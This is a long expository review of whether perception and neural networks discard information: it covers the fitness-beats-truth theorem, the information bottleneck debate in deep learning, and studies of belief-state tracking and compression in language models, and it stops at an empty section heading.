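In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues turn the argument into a theorem about two strategies that receive the same sensory signals. "Truth" finds the most probable state of the world for each signal and chooses the signal whose most probable state has the highest payoff. "Fitness-only" averages the payoff over all the states that could have produced the signal, weighted by their probabilities.

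In their example, three foods have payoffs of 20, 4 and 3. The first signal most probably comes from the food worth 4, and the second from the food worth 3, so Truth chooses the first. But the second signal has a 20% chance of coming from the food worth 20, compared with 8% for the first. The average payoff is 5 for the first signal and 6.6 for the second, so Fitness-only chooses the second and does better.

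The theorem states that, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least

(n − 3) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of sensory states. This is one third for four states and 98% for a hundred. Fitness-only can never have a lower expected payoff when choosing freely, because it maximizes that quantity directly. To get the formula, Prakash and colleagues count how often the two strategies would have the same favourite, treating the favourites as unrelated. In practice they may often coincide. If each signal nearly determines the state of the world, the most probable state dominates the average, and the two strategies usually agree.

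The larger problem is how the theorem defines truth. The Truth strategy keeps only the most probable state, while Fitness-only uses the full set of probabilities to pick the response with the highest expected payoff. Fitness-only therefore combines a calibrated belief with a sensible decision. Its win shows that a single best guess is a poor basis for action, but not that an organism does better with false beliefs, since Fitness-only uses more accurate information about the world than Truth does.

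The result in the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), depends on the assumption that perception infers states of the objective world. Hoffman and colleagues reject that assumption and say they adopted it only to compare the strategies. But the theorem can't establish how far perception departs from the world, because both strategies start from correct probabilities about the world.

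Prakash and colleagues add that the theorem still holds if payoffs change over time, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment. This is true, but changing payoffs make knowledge of the world more valuable. Suppose the organism becomes allergic to the food worth 20, so that its payoff falls to zero. The first signal is now worth 3.5 and the second 2.6. An organism that had stored only the old average payoff for each signal would keep choosing the second. To switch, it needs to know how likely each food is given each signal.

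### One perceptual system, many goals

Martínez's own counterexample to Hoffman also involves changing payoffs. Some bark beetles choose trees by both smell and bark colour. In the model, the best concentration of a chemical is 0.2 on dark bark and 0.8 on light bark, and the two kinds of tree are equally common. The beetle's sense of smell has no access to bark colour, but the part of the beetle that chooses a tree does.

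A smell code tuned to the payoffs on light bark earns 0.40 on average, and one tuned to both peaks earns 0.44. A code that preserves the order of the concentrations earns 0.66, if the beetle chooses the lowest signal on dark bark and the highest on light bark. Martínez finds that the order-preserving code earns more once the peaks are more than about 0.15 apart, the standard deviation of each payoff curve. When the curves mostly overlap, there is in effect one payoff function, and the code tuned to it earns more. The comparison somewhat favours the order-preserving code, because only that code is paired with a decision rule that uses bark colour.

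Suppose red mushrooms are poisonous under pines and edible under oaks, white ones are the reverse, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither the mushroom's colour nor the tree alone gives any information about whether the mushroom is edible, but together they give 1 bit. An information bottleneck applied to colour alone, with edibility as its target, would discard the colour at any β. De Llanza Varona and Martínez (2024), in *Synergy Makes Direct Perception Inefficient*, call information available only from such a combination synergistic. They conclude that each sense has to pass on information about what it senses, because information about the right action doesn't exist until the senses are combined.

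Other organisms use one sense for several goals. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) imagine a frog that needs moderately salty water for its eggs and fresh water for finding food. If very fresh and very salty pools look the same to the frog, it can tell where to lay its eggs but not where to look for food.

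Berke and colleagues tested the idea by simulating evolution in populations of 1,000 agents. Each agent saw each of 11 possible amounts of a resource as one of two colours. It always knew which payoff function applied and chose the colour with the higher expected payoff, but it could not change its code, the assignment of colours to amounts. Offspring inherited their parent's code with occasional mutations. Berke and colleagues called a code veridical if each colour covered an unbroken range of amounts, which is true of only about 1% of possible codes.

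With a single payoff function, veridical codes came to dominate in 8% of simulations. This rose to 12% with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Far fewer goals are needed if they differ enough. With two payoff functions, veridical codes dominated 91% of the time when the functions overlapped by half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth.

These winning codes were accurate but very incomplete. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of the final agents split the range of 11 amounts into a group of five and a group of six, so they could only tell small amounts from large ones. Such a code provides about 1 bit, whereas identifying the amount exactly takes 3.5 bits.

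The result also depends on assumptions about the world and the agent. Similar amounts must have similar payoffs, or an unbroken range has no advantage. Berke and colleagues excluded payoffs that only rise or only fall, because a code tuned to those would be veridical anyway. They also expect the result to extend to several perceptual dimensions only if there are many more goals than dimensions, because with enough dimensions each could specialize in one goal.

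The argument also assumes that perception stays the same when the goal changes. If perception adapted to the goal, each goal could have its own misleading interface. Berke and colleagues point to visual illusions, which persist even after people learn that they are illusions, but they acknowledge that the question is controversial. In the previous section's experiments, goals affected what people remembered, so the argument is probably stronger for seeing than for memory.

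Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a more general result about a fixed code that serves many tasks. Let f(x) be the value that a task assigns to state x. The task distance between two states is

σ²(x, x′) = average over tasks of (f(x) − f(x′))²

The agent estimates f(x) from the code, and its loss is the squared error. Merging two states increases the average loss if and only if their task distance is above zero. With enough capacity, the best codes therefore keep every distinction needed for some task. Adding tasks can only add to these distinctions, much as in the theorems about agents with many goals. With too little capacity, the best code merges the states whose differences matter least, giving more weight to common states and tasks.

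Dalla Riva calls this "ecological veridicality", a weaker standard than preserving order. In the bark-beetle model, concentrations of 0.1 and 0.3 have the same payoff on dark bark and practically no payoff on light bark. A code could merge them with almost no loss of payoff, even while keeping 0.2 separate. The two kinds of bark make it useful for the beetle to distinguish low concentrations from high ones, but distinguishing 0.1 from 0.3 would justify the extra bits only if the beetle had another goal.

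## Do neural networks learn by discarding what their task does not need?

Dalla Riva's theorem describes the best code for a given set of tasks, but a learning system may never find that code. A neural network trained to tell cats from dogs has only one task, and most of the information in a photograph is irrelevant to it. In the late 2010s, some researchers argued that such networks work well because training makes them discard the irrelevant information.

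A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, its activation function. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on a set of labelled examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes the small change to the weights that would most reduce the error on that batch, and makes the change. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch.

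The aim of training is generalization, which means correctly labelling examples outside the training set. Large networks often generalize well even though they have enough weights to memorize their training set, and researchers have long tried to explain why.

### Fitting, then compression

In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky pointed out that the layers of a network form a chain, Y–X–T₁–T₂–…, in which each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it. By the data processing inequality, information about both the input and the label cannot increase from one layer to the next. They suggested plotting every layer on an information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. They also proposed that training moves the layers towards the bottleneck limit, where a layer has the most information about the label possible at its rate.

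Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tried this on a network small enough to go through every possible input. The input was 12 binary digits, with all 4,096 patterns equally likely, so it carried 12 bits of information. The digits stood for 12 points on a sphere, and the label was one of two classes, unaffected by rotating the sphere. This symmetry sorts the patterns into 64 groups, so at most 6 of the 12 bits could matter for the label. The label was very slightly random, and the input gave 0.99 bits of information about it.

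The network's layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Its activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens near −1 and 1. To estimate the information in a layer, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into. They ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. They did this throughout training for 50 networks, each with its own random starting weights and training examples.

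When the training set contained 85% of the patterns, the layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred epochs. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, they lost information about the input, while their information about the label mostly kept rising. By the end of this second stage, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the compression phase, the layers were very close to the bottleneck limit.

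Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of the training batches. Early in training, different batches change the weights in similar ways. Once the errors are small, the changes mostly differ from batch to batch, and the weights wander at random. They argued that this wandering makes the weights as random as they can be while the error stays low, which removes details of the input that the label doesn't depend on. They believed this was largely why deep networks don't overfit to accidental features of their training examples. It would also explain why depth helps, because each layer only has to compress the previous one a little further. A network with six hidden layers (the layers between input and output) learned the task within 400 epochs, while one with a single hidden layer still hadn't after 10,000.

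When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, however, the compression phase removed information about the label as well. They said that the two phases needed checking on larger problems. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they measured only the disagreement between batches, not the information in the layers.

### Changing the activation function

Saxe, Dapello and Kolchinsky (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code and then replaced tanh with ReLU. ReLU is a more popular activation function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The ReLU layers gained information about the input throughout training and never compressed it, but the network still generalized well.

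Saxe and colleagues also tested the explanation based on randomness. When they removed the randomness by using the whole training set at each step instead of a random batch, the tanh networks compressed just as much. And in networks that did not compress, the updates from different batches still went from similar to dissimilar. They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random steps affect how much the final weights vary from one training run to another. The rate depends on how uncertain the input remains given a layer's activity in a single trained network, and there is no general reason why more variation in the weights should increase that uncertainty.

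Networks that compressed their input also did not always generalize well, and the same was true of networks that did not compress. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed its input but overfitted. None of the linear networks, whose neurons have no nonlinear activation function, compressed their input, but some generalized well and others badly.

In another experiment, Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the label and 70 were pure noise. The network's information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the relevant inputs kept rising. Total information also rose, so the information plane showed no compression. The network lost information about the noise while it was still fitting the data. The experiment shows that networks can drop irrelevant information when it would make their predictions worse,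 but not that they drop irrelevant information that does no harm.

### What the bins measure

An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activity. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the true mutual information between input and activity is therefore useless for studying training.

In their simplest example, a single tanh neuron receives one of four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 or 3, and has to distinguish the 3 from the rest. Training makes its output roughly tanh(w(x − 2.3)), with a weight w that keeps growing. The table shows what happens to the information if we measure it with 30 bins, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did.

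| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Information with 30 bins (bits) | True information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.49, −0.32, −0.13, 0.07 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.99995, −0.997, −0.86, 0.60 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.999999999, −0.999996, −0.99, 0.89 | 0.81 | 2 |

At any weight except zero, the four outputs are all different, so anyone who knew the exact output could work out the input, and the true information is 2 bits. The binned figure falls to 0.81 bits because the outputs for three of the inputs move so close together that they share a bin. Since 0.81 bits is exactly the entropy of the label, the neuron appears to have discarded everything else about its input. With bins a thousandth wide, the figure in the last row would be 1.5 bits.

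The same holds for whole networks whose activation functions always increase, as tanh does. For practically any weights, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the input if there are finitely many possible inputs, and is infinite if the inputs are continuous. Neither value changes during training. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the published plots reflected clustering, the tendency of a layer's responses to different inputs to bunch together. ReLU is flat only for negative inputs, so positive inputs can spread further apart as the weights grow, which offsets the bunching at zero.

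Mutual information becomes meaningful if the network itself is noisy, because noise makes nearby outputs impossible to tell apart. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore added a little noise to every hidden neuron. The noise hardly affected performance. A digit classifier with noise of standard deviation 0.1 averaged 51 errors, compared with 50 for the same classifier without noise.

In a noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, the rate fell during training as inputs with the same label moved closer together. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights so that most neurons stayed off the flat ends of the activation function, compression almost disappeared. Test accuracy was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it, which is more evidence that compression isn't what makes networks generalize. But they also found compression in a linear network and in a small network with "leaky"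 ReLU neurons, which have no flat part. Saxe and colleagues were therefore right that the activation function matters, but compression doesn't require one that flattens out.

The digit classifier shows how little a network may discard. Goldfeld and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron's output was positive or negative, and nearly all of 10,000 images produced a unique pattern in every layer. In the last two layers, however, images of the same digit lay much closer together than images of different digits. The network had made the digit easy to read without removing the other information about the image. Martínez draws a similar distinction between information that is present in the visual system and information that a simple decoder can use.

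### Later measurements

Researchers have since found compression in some ReLU networks using other estimates of information. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) summarize this work in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. In 2019, Gabrié and colleagues found that ReLU networks can compress when the input mixes relevant and irrelevant information, which agrees with the experiment on 70 noisy inputs. In 2023, Wickstrøm and colleagues reported a fitting phase and a compression phase in VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers. Their estimates obeyed the data processing inequality in all but one layer. True mutual information always obeys this inequality, so the exception suggests that the estimates are not exactly mutual information. Geiger concluded in a 2022 review that the choice of estimator strongly affects the results of such studies.

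Some recent papers measure something else instead. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, start from synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. For a network that is always right, their replacement for the rate comes to

(1/2N) Σ [ I(feature i; output) + I(all other features; output) ]

where N is the number of input features. In the wood where only a mushroom's colour and the tree above it together show whether the mushroom is edible, every term is zero. If colour alone determined edibility, the sum would come to half a bit. The correct output carries 1 bit about the input in both cases, so the formula penalizes reliance on a few features rather than the amount of information.

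This quantity fell during training with all five activation functions that Westphal and colleagues tried, including ReLU. It also fell in ResNet image classifiers and in some training runs of the language model BERT. This regular pattern doesn't establish the original claim, because a network can rely less on individual features without discarding anything. Westphal and colleagues also estimate the quantity by binning, and they first reduce each photograph from 3,072 numbers to 50.

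They do report a link between synergy and generalization. They measured the synergy between an image and the random cropping and flipping applied to it in training, estimating it from how well a second network could imitate the first. Across ResNets with 20 to 110 layers, more of this synergy went with a smaller gap between training and test performance (r = −0.79). They did not test whether compression in their new information plane correlates with generalization.

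Spiridonov and colleagues avoid mutual information. They study convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same small filters to every patch of its input. They fit a linear decoder to reconstruct a patch from the layer's output for that patch, then calculate what share of the patch's variance the decoder recovers. This measures what one layer loses from its own input, not what the whole network has lost from the photograph.

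Spiridonov and colleagues examined nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In seven of them, the recoverable share fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. Most of this drop would happen without training. When they replaced a layer's trained weights with random ones, the recoverable share changed little on average. Across 13 networks, including four trained on smaller photographs, the share for trained layers ranged from 10 percentage points below that for random layers to 4 points above it, and was lower in 10 networks. A better predictor of the recoverable share was how many independent directions the patches varied in, compared with how many numbers the layer could output. A layer with enough outputs for all of these directions lost almost nothing, even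 deep in the network.

The task affected how much of the variance was recoverable. In the last layer of VGG16, it was 98% after training on ten classes of photograph and 75% after training on a hundred. Random weights in that layer gave nearly the same difference, so it must come from what the earlier layers pass on. A network with only ten classes to separate has probably simplified its activity before the last layer, so that layer has less information to lose. The study didn't test whether this affects generalization.

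### When the input determines the label

The bottleneck would be an odd description of most classifiers even if information could be measured perfectly. In a typical set of labelled photographs, each photograph has one label, so the label is a function of the input. Each bit about the label then requires exactly one bit of rate, as with the mushrooms that were always harmless or always harmful, so varying β can produce only a full copy of the label or nothing.

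Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) also conclude, in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, that an optimal code need not be interesting. Handwritten digits carry about 3.3 bits of label information. A code that gives the digit half the time and a blank otherwise keeps half of this information at half the rate, which is optimal. Any code that sorts the ten digits into groups is also optimal, whichever digits it puts together. For the same reason, grouping border collies with golden retrievers scores no better under the bottleneck than grouping them with teapots, provided the groups are equally common.

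They confirmed this on MNIST. With the ordinary objective, their network produced only three kinds of code: an uncompressed one, one with a tight cluster for each digit, and one with everything in a single cluster. With an objective that penalizes the square of the rate, it also produced codes with six or three clusters. In one three-cluster code, the 1 and the 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs grouped the digits differently.

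If a network labels every training example correctly, its last hidden layer must contain all the information about those labels, and by the data processing inequality so must every earlier layer. The layers can then differ only in how much other information they keep. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had also suggested that deeper layers give up some information about the label in exchange for more compression, which is impossible in such a network. Their experiment allowed a small trade-off because its labels were slightly random, but Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that the possible trade-off shrinks to zero as the randomness does.

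Classifier training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average of ln(1/q), where q is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss falls as a layer's information about the label increases and becomes easier to use, but it includes no penalty for the rate. A layer that keeps only the label therefore does no better than one that keeps the label and the entire photograph. If a trained network has discarded harmless information, the cause must be its architecture or the way training proceeds, because the objective didn't require the network to discard it.

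### Compression by design

The alternative is to charge for the rate explicitly. Alemi and colleagues introduced the best-known way to do this, the deep variational information bottleneck, in a paper that appeared in 2017. For each input x, the encoder outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve, and the representation t is a random draw from it. A decoder then assigns a probability q(y|t) to each possible label. With β in its usual place here, training minimizes

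average of D(p(t|x)‖r(t)) + β × average of ln (1/q(y|t))

where r(t) is a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard bell curve with its centre at 0 and a spread of 1.

Both terms stand in for quantities that are too hard to calculate for a large network. The true rate, I(X;T), is the average divergence between p(t|x) and the overall distribution p(t). The first term replaces p(t) with r(t), which overstates the rate by exactly D(p(t)‖r(t)), so the term is never too low. The second term is the cross-entropy loss. It is at least H(Y|T), because no decoder can predict the label better than the representation allows, so H(Y) minus the loss is a lower bound on I(T;Y). Lowering the sum of the two terms therefore lowers an upper bound on the bottleneck objective I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

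Suppose the representation is a single number. If the encoder maps a photograph to a bell curve centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first term is about 5.5 bits. If it maps every photograph to the standard bell curve, the term is zero, but the representation gives the decoder no information about the label.

This kind of compression differs from the compression phase that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described. It happens because the training objective penalizes information, and noise in the representation makes the rate finite and meaningful. Kolchinsky and colleagues' experiments directly compare training with and without such a penalty, although they estimated the rate in a different way. Their network passed each digit through a noisy layer of only two neurons. Without a penalty, it labelled nearly all the training images correctly, and the layer kept about 11.5 bits about each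 image. Even a small penalty reduced this to about 3.3 bits, just enough to identify the digit, so ordinary training had left about 8 bits in the layer that the task did not need.

The two neurons were linear, so their outputs could spread far enough apart to make the noise largely irrelevant. A network with a limited output range might have kept less information.

### Does compression lead to generalization?

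Saxe and colleagues found networks that generalize without compressing, so compression isn't necessary for generalization. It isn't sufficient either, because a network could memorize the label of every training example and output only that. Its representation would be perfectly compressed on the training set but useless for new inputs.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, therefore proved an upper bound on the generalization error that depends on two kinds of information. One is what a layer keeps about the input beyond what the label gives, I(X;T|Y). The other is how much the encoder depends on the particular training set, which reflects memorization. If both are small, the network must generalize. They describe this as one way to control the error but not a necessary one, which is consistent with ReLU networks that generalize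 without compressing. *Conjugate Learning Theory*, by Qi (2026), also derives bounds on the generalization error, which depend on three factors: the information lost in irreversible layers, the largest possible loss, and how much uncertainty remains in the relation between features and labels.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares several such quantities for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The sum of Kawaguchi and colleagues' two terms had a correlation of 0.84 with the generalization gap, the difference between test loss and training loss. The unnecessary information alone, averaged over layers, had a correlation of 0.21, but its rank correlation was 0.85, about the same as the sum's 0.84. Networks that kept more unnecessary information therefore tended to generalize worse, although not in proportion.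 The networks also differed in batch size and other settings, which could affect compression and generalization independently.

Yang and colleagues propose measuring the compression of the network instead of its input. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same photographs and the same untrained network, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them in blocks, and after each block both train their networks on all the labels sent so far. The better the network predicts the next block, the fewer bits Alice needs to send it. A label with a predicted probability of 1/4, for example, takes 2 bits. The prequential regret, as Yang and colleagues call it, is the total number of bits Alice sends minus the number the fully trained network would have needed for the same labels.

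By the end, Bob has the trained network too, although Alice never sent him any weights. Intuitively, the extra bits must therefore have described it. Yang and colleagues proved that the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, provided that the network fits its training data closely and many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights. That description length is at least as large as the memorization term of Kawaguchi and colleagues, so a network with a small regret also has an encoder that depends little on its training set.

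Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalization gap, and the correlation was about as high for 99 networks trained on a version with a hundred classes. This is not very surprising, because the network has not yet trained on the labels in each new block, so the bits Alice sends are its test loss at that stage. Subtracting the final training loss gives the regret, which is therefore very close to the generalization gap averaged over training sets of different sizes. The regret is a convenient way to estimate generalization without setting test data aside, but its high correlation with the gap is little evidence about whether compression causes generalization.

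Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of test errors from the regret, but the limit is too loose to exclude anything. Their proof treats the split into training and test examples as random and has to encode which split occurred. If there are N possible splits, the theorem excludes only results with a probability below 1/N under a random split. It allows even a network that gets every test example wrong, because a random split puts all of those errors in the test set with probability at least 1/N.

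## What do large language models keep from their training text?

A large language model has a much broader target than a network trained to read handwritten digits, which needs very little of each image. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The source X is the text so far, and the target Y is the text that follows.

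Almost any fact about the world can help predict how some text continues. Continuing a recipe takes some knowledge of what heat does to eggs, and continuing the record of a chess game takes knowledge of where the pieces are. Even a spelling mistake is relevant, because a writer who has made one is more likely to make another. An information bottleneck whose target is the text's continuation would therefore keep much more than one whose target is a single label.

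As with classifiers, nothing in the training objective makes the model discard information it doesn't need for its predictions. *What do your logits know?* (2026) adds that the architecture works against compression. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a list of numbers called the residual stream instead of replacing the list. Information therefore tends to stay in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

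### Tracking hidden states

Good prediction can require tracking something the text never states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a machine that cycles through three hidden states. It outputs 0 in the first, 1 in the second, and either digit with equal probability in the third. Someone who starts reading partway through has to work out the machine's state from the digits.

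If the reader has seen only "01", the 0 can't have been the random digit, because a random digit is always followed by 0, so the random digit comes next. If the reader has seen "10", either digit could have been the random one, and the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two cases differ in the digit after next, which is certainly 0 after "01" but is 1 with probability 3/4 after "10".

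The reader's probabilities for the hidden states make up a belief state, b. When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new b(j) = Σ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x)

The sum runs over the old states i. P(x, j | i) is the probability that a machine in state i outputs x and moves to state j, and P(x) is the probability of x under the old belief. Like the causal states of the flashing lamp, the belief state contains all the information the past provides about the future. A code for the whole future has to distinguish "01" from "10", which a code for the next digit alone could merge.

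Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such machines, then tried to recover the belief states with a linear decoder. One machine has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible belief states form a fractal. A linear projection of the 64 numbers in the final residual stream reproduced this fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input.

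Another machine outputs two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two match. The network represented the machine's 36 belief states differently, even though many of them give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between its representations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). These distinctions were present across the layers taken together but not in the final layer, which only has to produce the next token. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same kind of geometry in recurrent networks, an older type that reads text one token at a time.

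*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that a hidden machine generates all the text in these toy languages. A transformer that can track beliefs in them might not do so in English.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues answer part of this objection in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). They gave six ordinary language models, without further training, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden machines, 30 of them newly designed. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After 15,000 letters, linear decoders recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and the machine. They then replaced the belief in a model's activity at the last ten positions with a different one. The model's predictions shifted to match the new belief, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

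Those R² values are somewhat inflated. Decoders also did surprisingly well on most sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one, and Balcells and colleagues selected machines that the models could predict well. The sequences were also just strings of Fs, Qs and Vs. In ordinary text, nobody knows the true hidden states, so a decoder's output can't be checked against them. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for the characteristic shapes of belief states in large pretrained models without knowing the true states. It warns that a group of features can form the right shape just by covering different contexts, without representing any uncertainty.

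These experiments show that language models can track hidden states, including unfamiliar ones, but they don't show how much of the world the models track when processing newspaper text.

### Compression during pretraining

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured what models keep from ordinary web text. The bins that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used for small networks would take far too much memory in a large model, so Conklin and colleagues used a "soft entropy" estimator:

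1. Scale every representation in a layer to the same length, so that only its direction counts.
2. Choose 100 directions at random.
3. Divide each representation among these directions, giving larger shares to the ones it points towards. The shares are proportional to exp(cos/ε), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two and ε sets how sharply the shares favour the closest direction.
4. Average the shares over all representations and compute the entropy of the result.
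5. Do the same for the representations of each input separately, average those entropies, and subtract the average from the total.

The difference, averaged over layers and rescaled, is the estimate of I(X;T). Like the older binning estimates, it measures how tightly representations of the same input cluster, not whether their exact values still identify the input. Conklin and colleagues therefore present their figures as useful for comparing models on the same data, not as true entropies.

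The input X should be all the text so far, but most long passages occur only once, so there is nothing to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore used sequences of one to four tokens. In the three-token version, X is the current token and the two before it, and Y is the next three tokens. The target includes several later tokens because later positions in a transformer can use the representation formed at an earlier one, so training on those tokens also shapes that representation. This may also be why Shai's networks kept more information than predicting the next token required.

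The main test used OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) whose developers published copies saved during pretraining. At first, its representations gained information about both the current token and the next one. When the prediction loss began to level off, information about the current token started to fall, while information about the next token held steady. This second phase took up most of pretraining. The two phases resemble the disputed pattern in small classifiers. With three or four tokens of context, both kinds of information fell together. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this is because the same kind of text serves as both input and target.

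A 32-billion-parameter version followed the same path, but a 1-billion-parameter version did not. It gained information as the others had, then wavered and drifted slowly away from the bottleneck limit. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, also failed to get close to the limit. In the Pythia family, however, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Pythia models were trained on only about 7% as much text as OLMo2. Conklin and colleagues think that a small model can compress a small amount of text but not a large amount, and that the larger Pythia model needed more training. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the exceptions.

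Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured compression in a different way. They calculated the effective rank of the final layer:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th independent direction. If the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, the effective rank is 100. During the pretraining of OLMo and Pythia models, it collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again. It did so even in models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, so whether small models compress depends on the measure.

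A model can also keep what it needs while its effective rank falls. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on multiple-choice science questions fell from 84% to 23%, about the level of guessing. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%, so the lower-variance directions contained most of what the questions required.

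### Does better compression make a better model?

Conklin and colleagues compared 47 open models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following.

| What the model's representations contain | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token, I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token, I(T;Y) | 0.08 |
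| Ratio of the two, I(T;Y)/I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

The last row shows preference information, which is how much the representation revealed about which of a prompt's two answers human raters had preferred. Preference information predicted scores on the instruction-following benchmark (0.39), but the ratio did not (0.07).

The correlation of 0.76 is high, but it has a fairly ordinary explanation. As Conklin and colleagues point out, the preferred answers in this dataset are often also the more correct ones. A model that separates preferred answers from rejected ones can therefore tell good answers from bad, which is much the same ability that the benchmarks test. The models also differ in size, data and training method, and any of these could affect both representations and scores. Nobody has yet changed the amount of preference information in a model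 to see whether its performance changes too.

The ratio is supposed to show how close a model is to optimal compression. Conklin and colleagues could not compute the true bottleneck frontier for large vocabularies, so they used the line I(X;T) = I(T;Y) as the limit. The data processing inequality rules out ratios above 1, but even the best code usually has a ratio below 1. A perfect, minimal memory of the flashing lamp, for example, would have a ratio of 0.27. A low ratio can therefore result from text that is hard to predict rather than from a model that compresses poorly.

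This looseness alone would make models look worse than they are. The true frontier lies on or below the line, so any model close to the line would also be close to the frontier. The short contexts cause a bigger problem, because the inequality holds only if the representation gets all its information about Y from X. The models read up to 512 tokens, so when X is just the current token, the representation can also use earlier tokens to predict the next one. I(T;Y) can then exceed I(X;T), and the line is no longer a limit. Some of the four-token estimates do cross it, although Conklin and colleagues attribute this to sparse data.

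The claim that language models compress their training text optimally is therefore not established. The ratio is still a reasonable way to compare models by how much their representations reflect the upcoming text relative to the text just read.

### Do models compress more than people?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with human categories. They used three psychology studies from the 1970s that together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. In these studies, people rated, for example, how typical a robin or a bat is of birds.

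The researchers sorted each model's representations of the items into as many groups as people had used. These groups agreed fairly well with the human categories, at about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. But the models captured little of the structure within the categories. In most models, the similarity between an item and its category name correlated below 0.2 with human ratings of how typical the item was. In BERT, the correlation was 0.38.

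To compare efficiency, Shani and colleagues scored every grouping by

I(X;T) + β × (average squared distance from the centre of the group)

where X is the item, T is its group, and a lower score is better. All the models' groupings scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, whereas people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them reason flexibly.

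However, the comparison favours the models. It has no target variable, so the distortion is the distance between a model's own representations. The models' groups came from k-means, an algorithm that forms groups with small squared distances in that same space. People formed their categories for other purposes, so there is no reason to expect those categories to minimize distances inside a language model. The result could be different with a loss closer to what people use words for. In the colour-naming study by Zaslavsky and colleagues, where the target was what a listener needs to infer, human languages came close to the optimum.

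Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between their efficiency score and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Conklin's ratio did correlate with benchmark scores. The results differ mostly because the two studies define efficiency differently. The weak match with typicality is better evidence that models and people organize categories differently, because it doesn't depend on the efficiency score.

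### What later training changes

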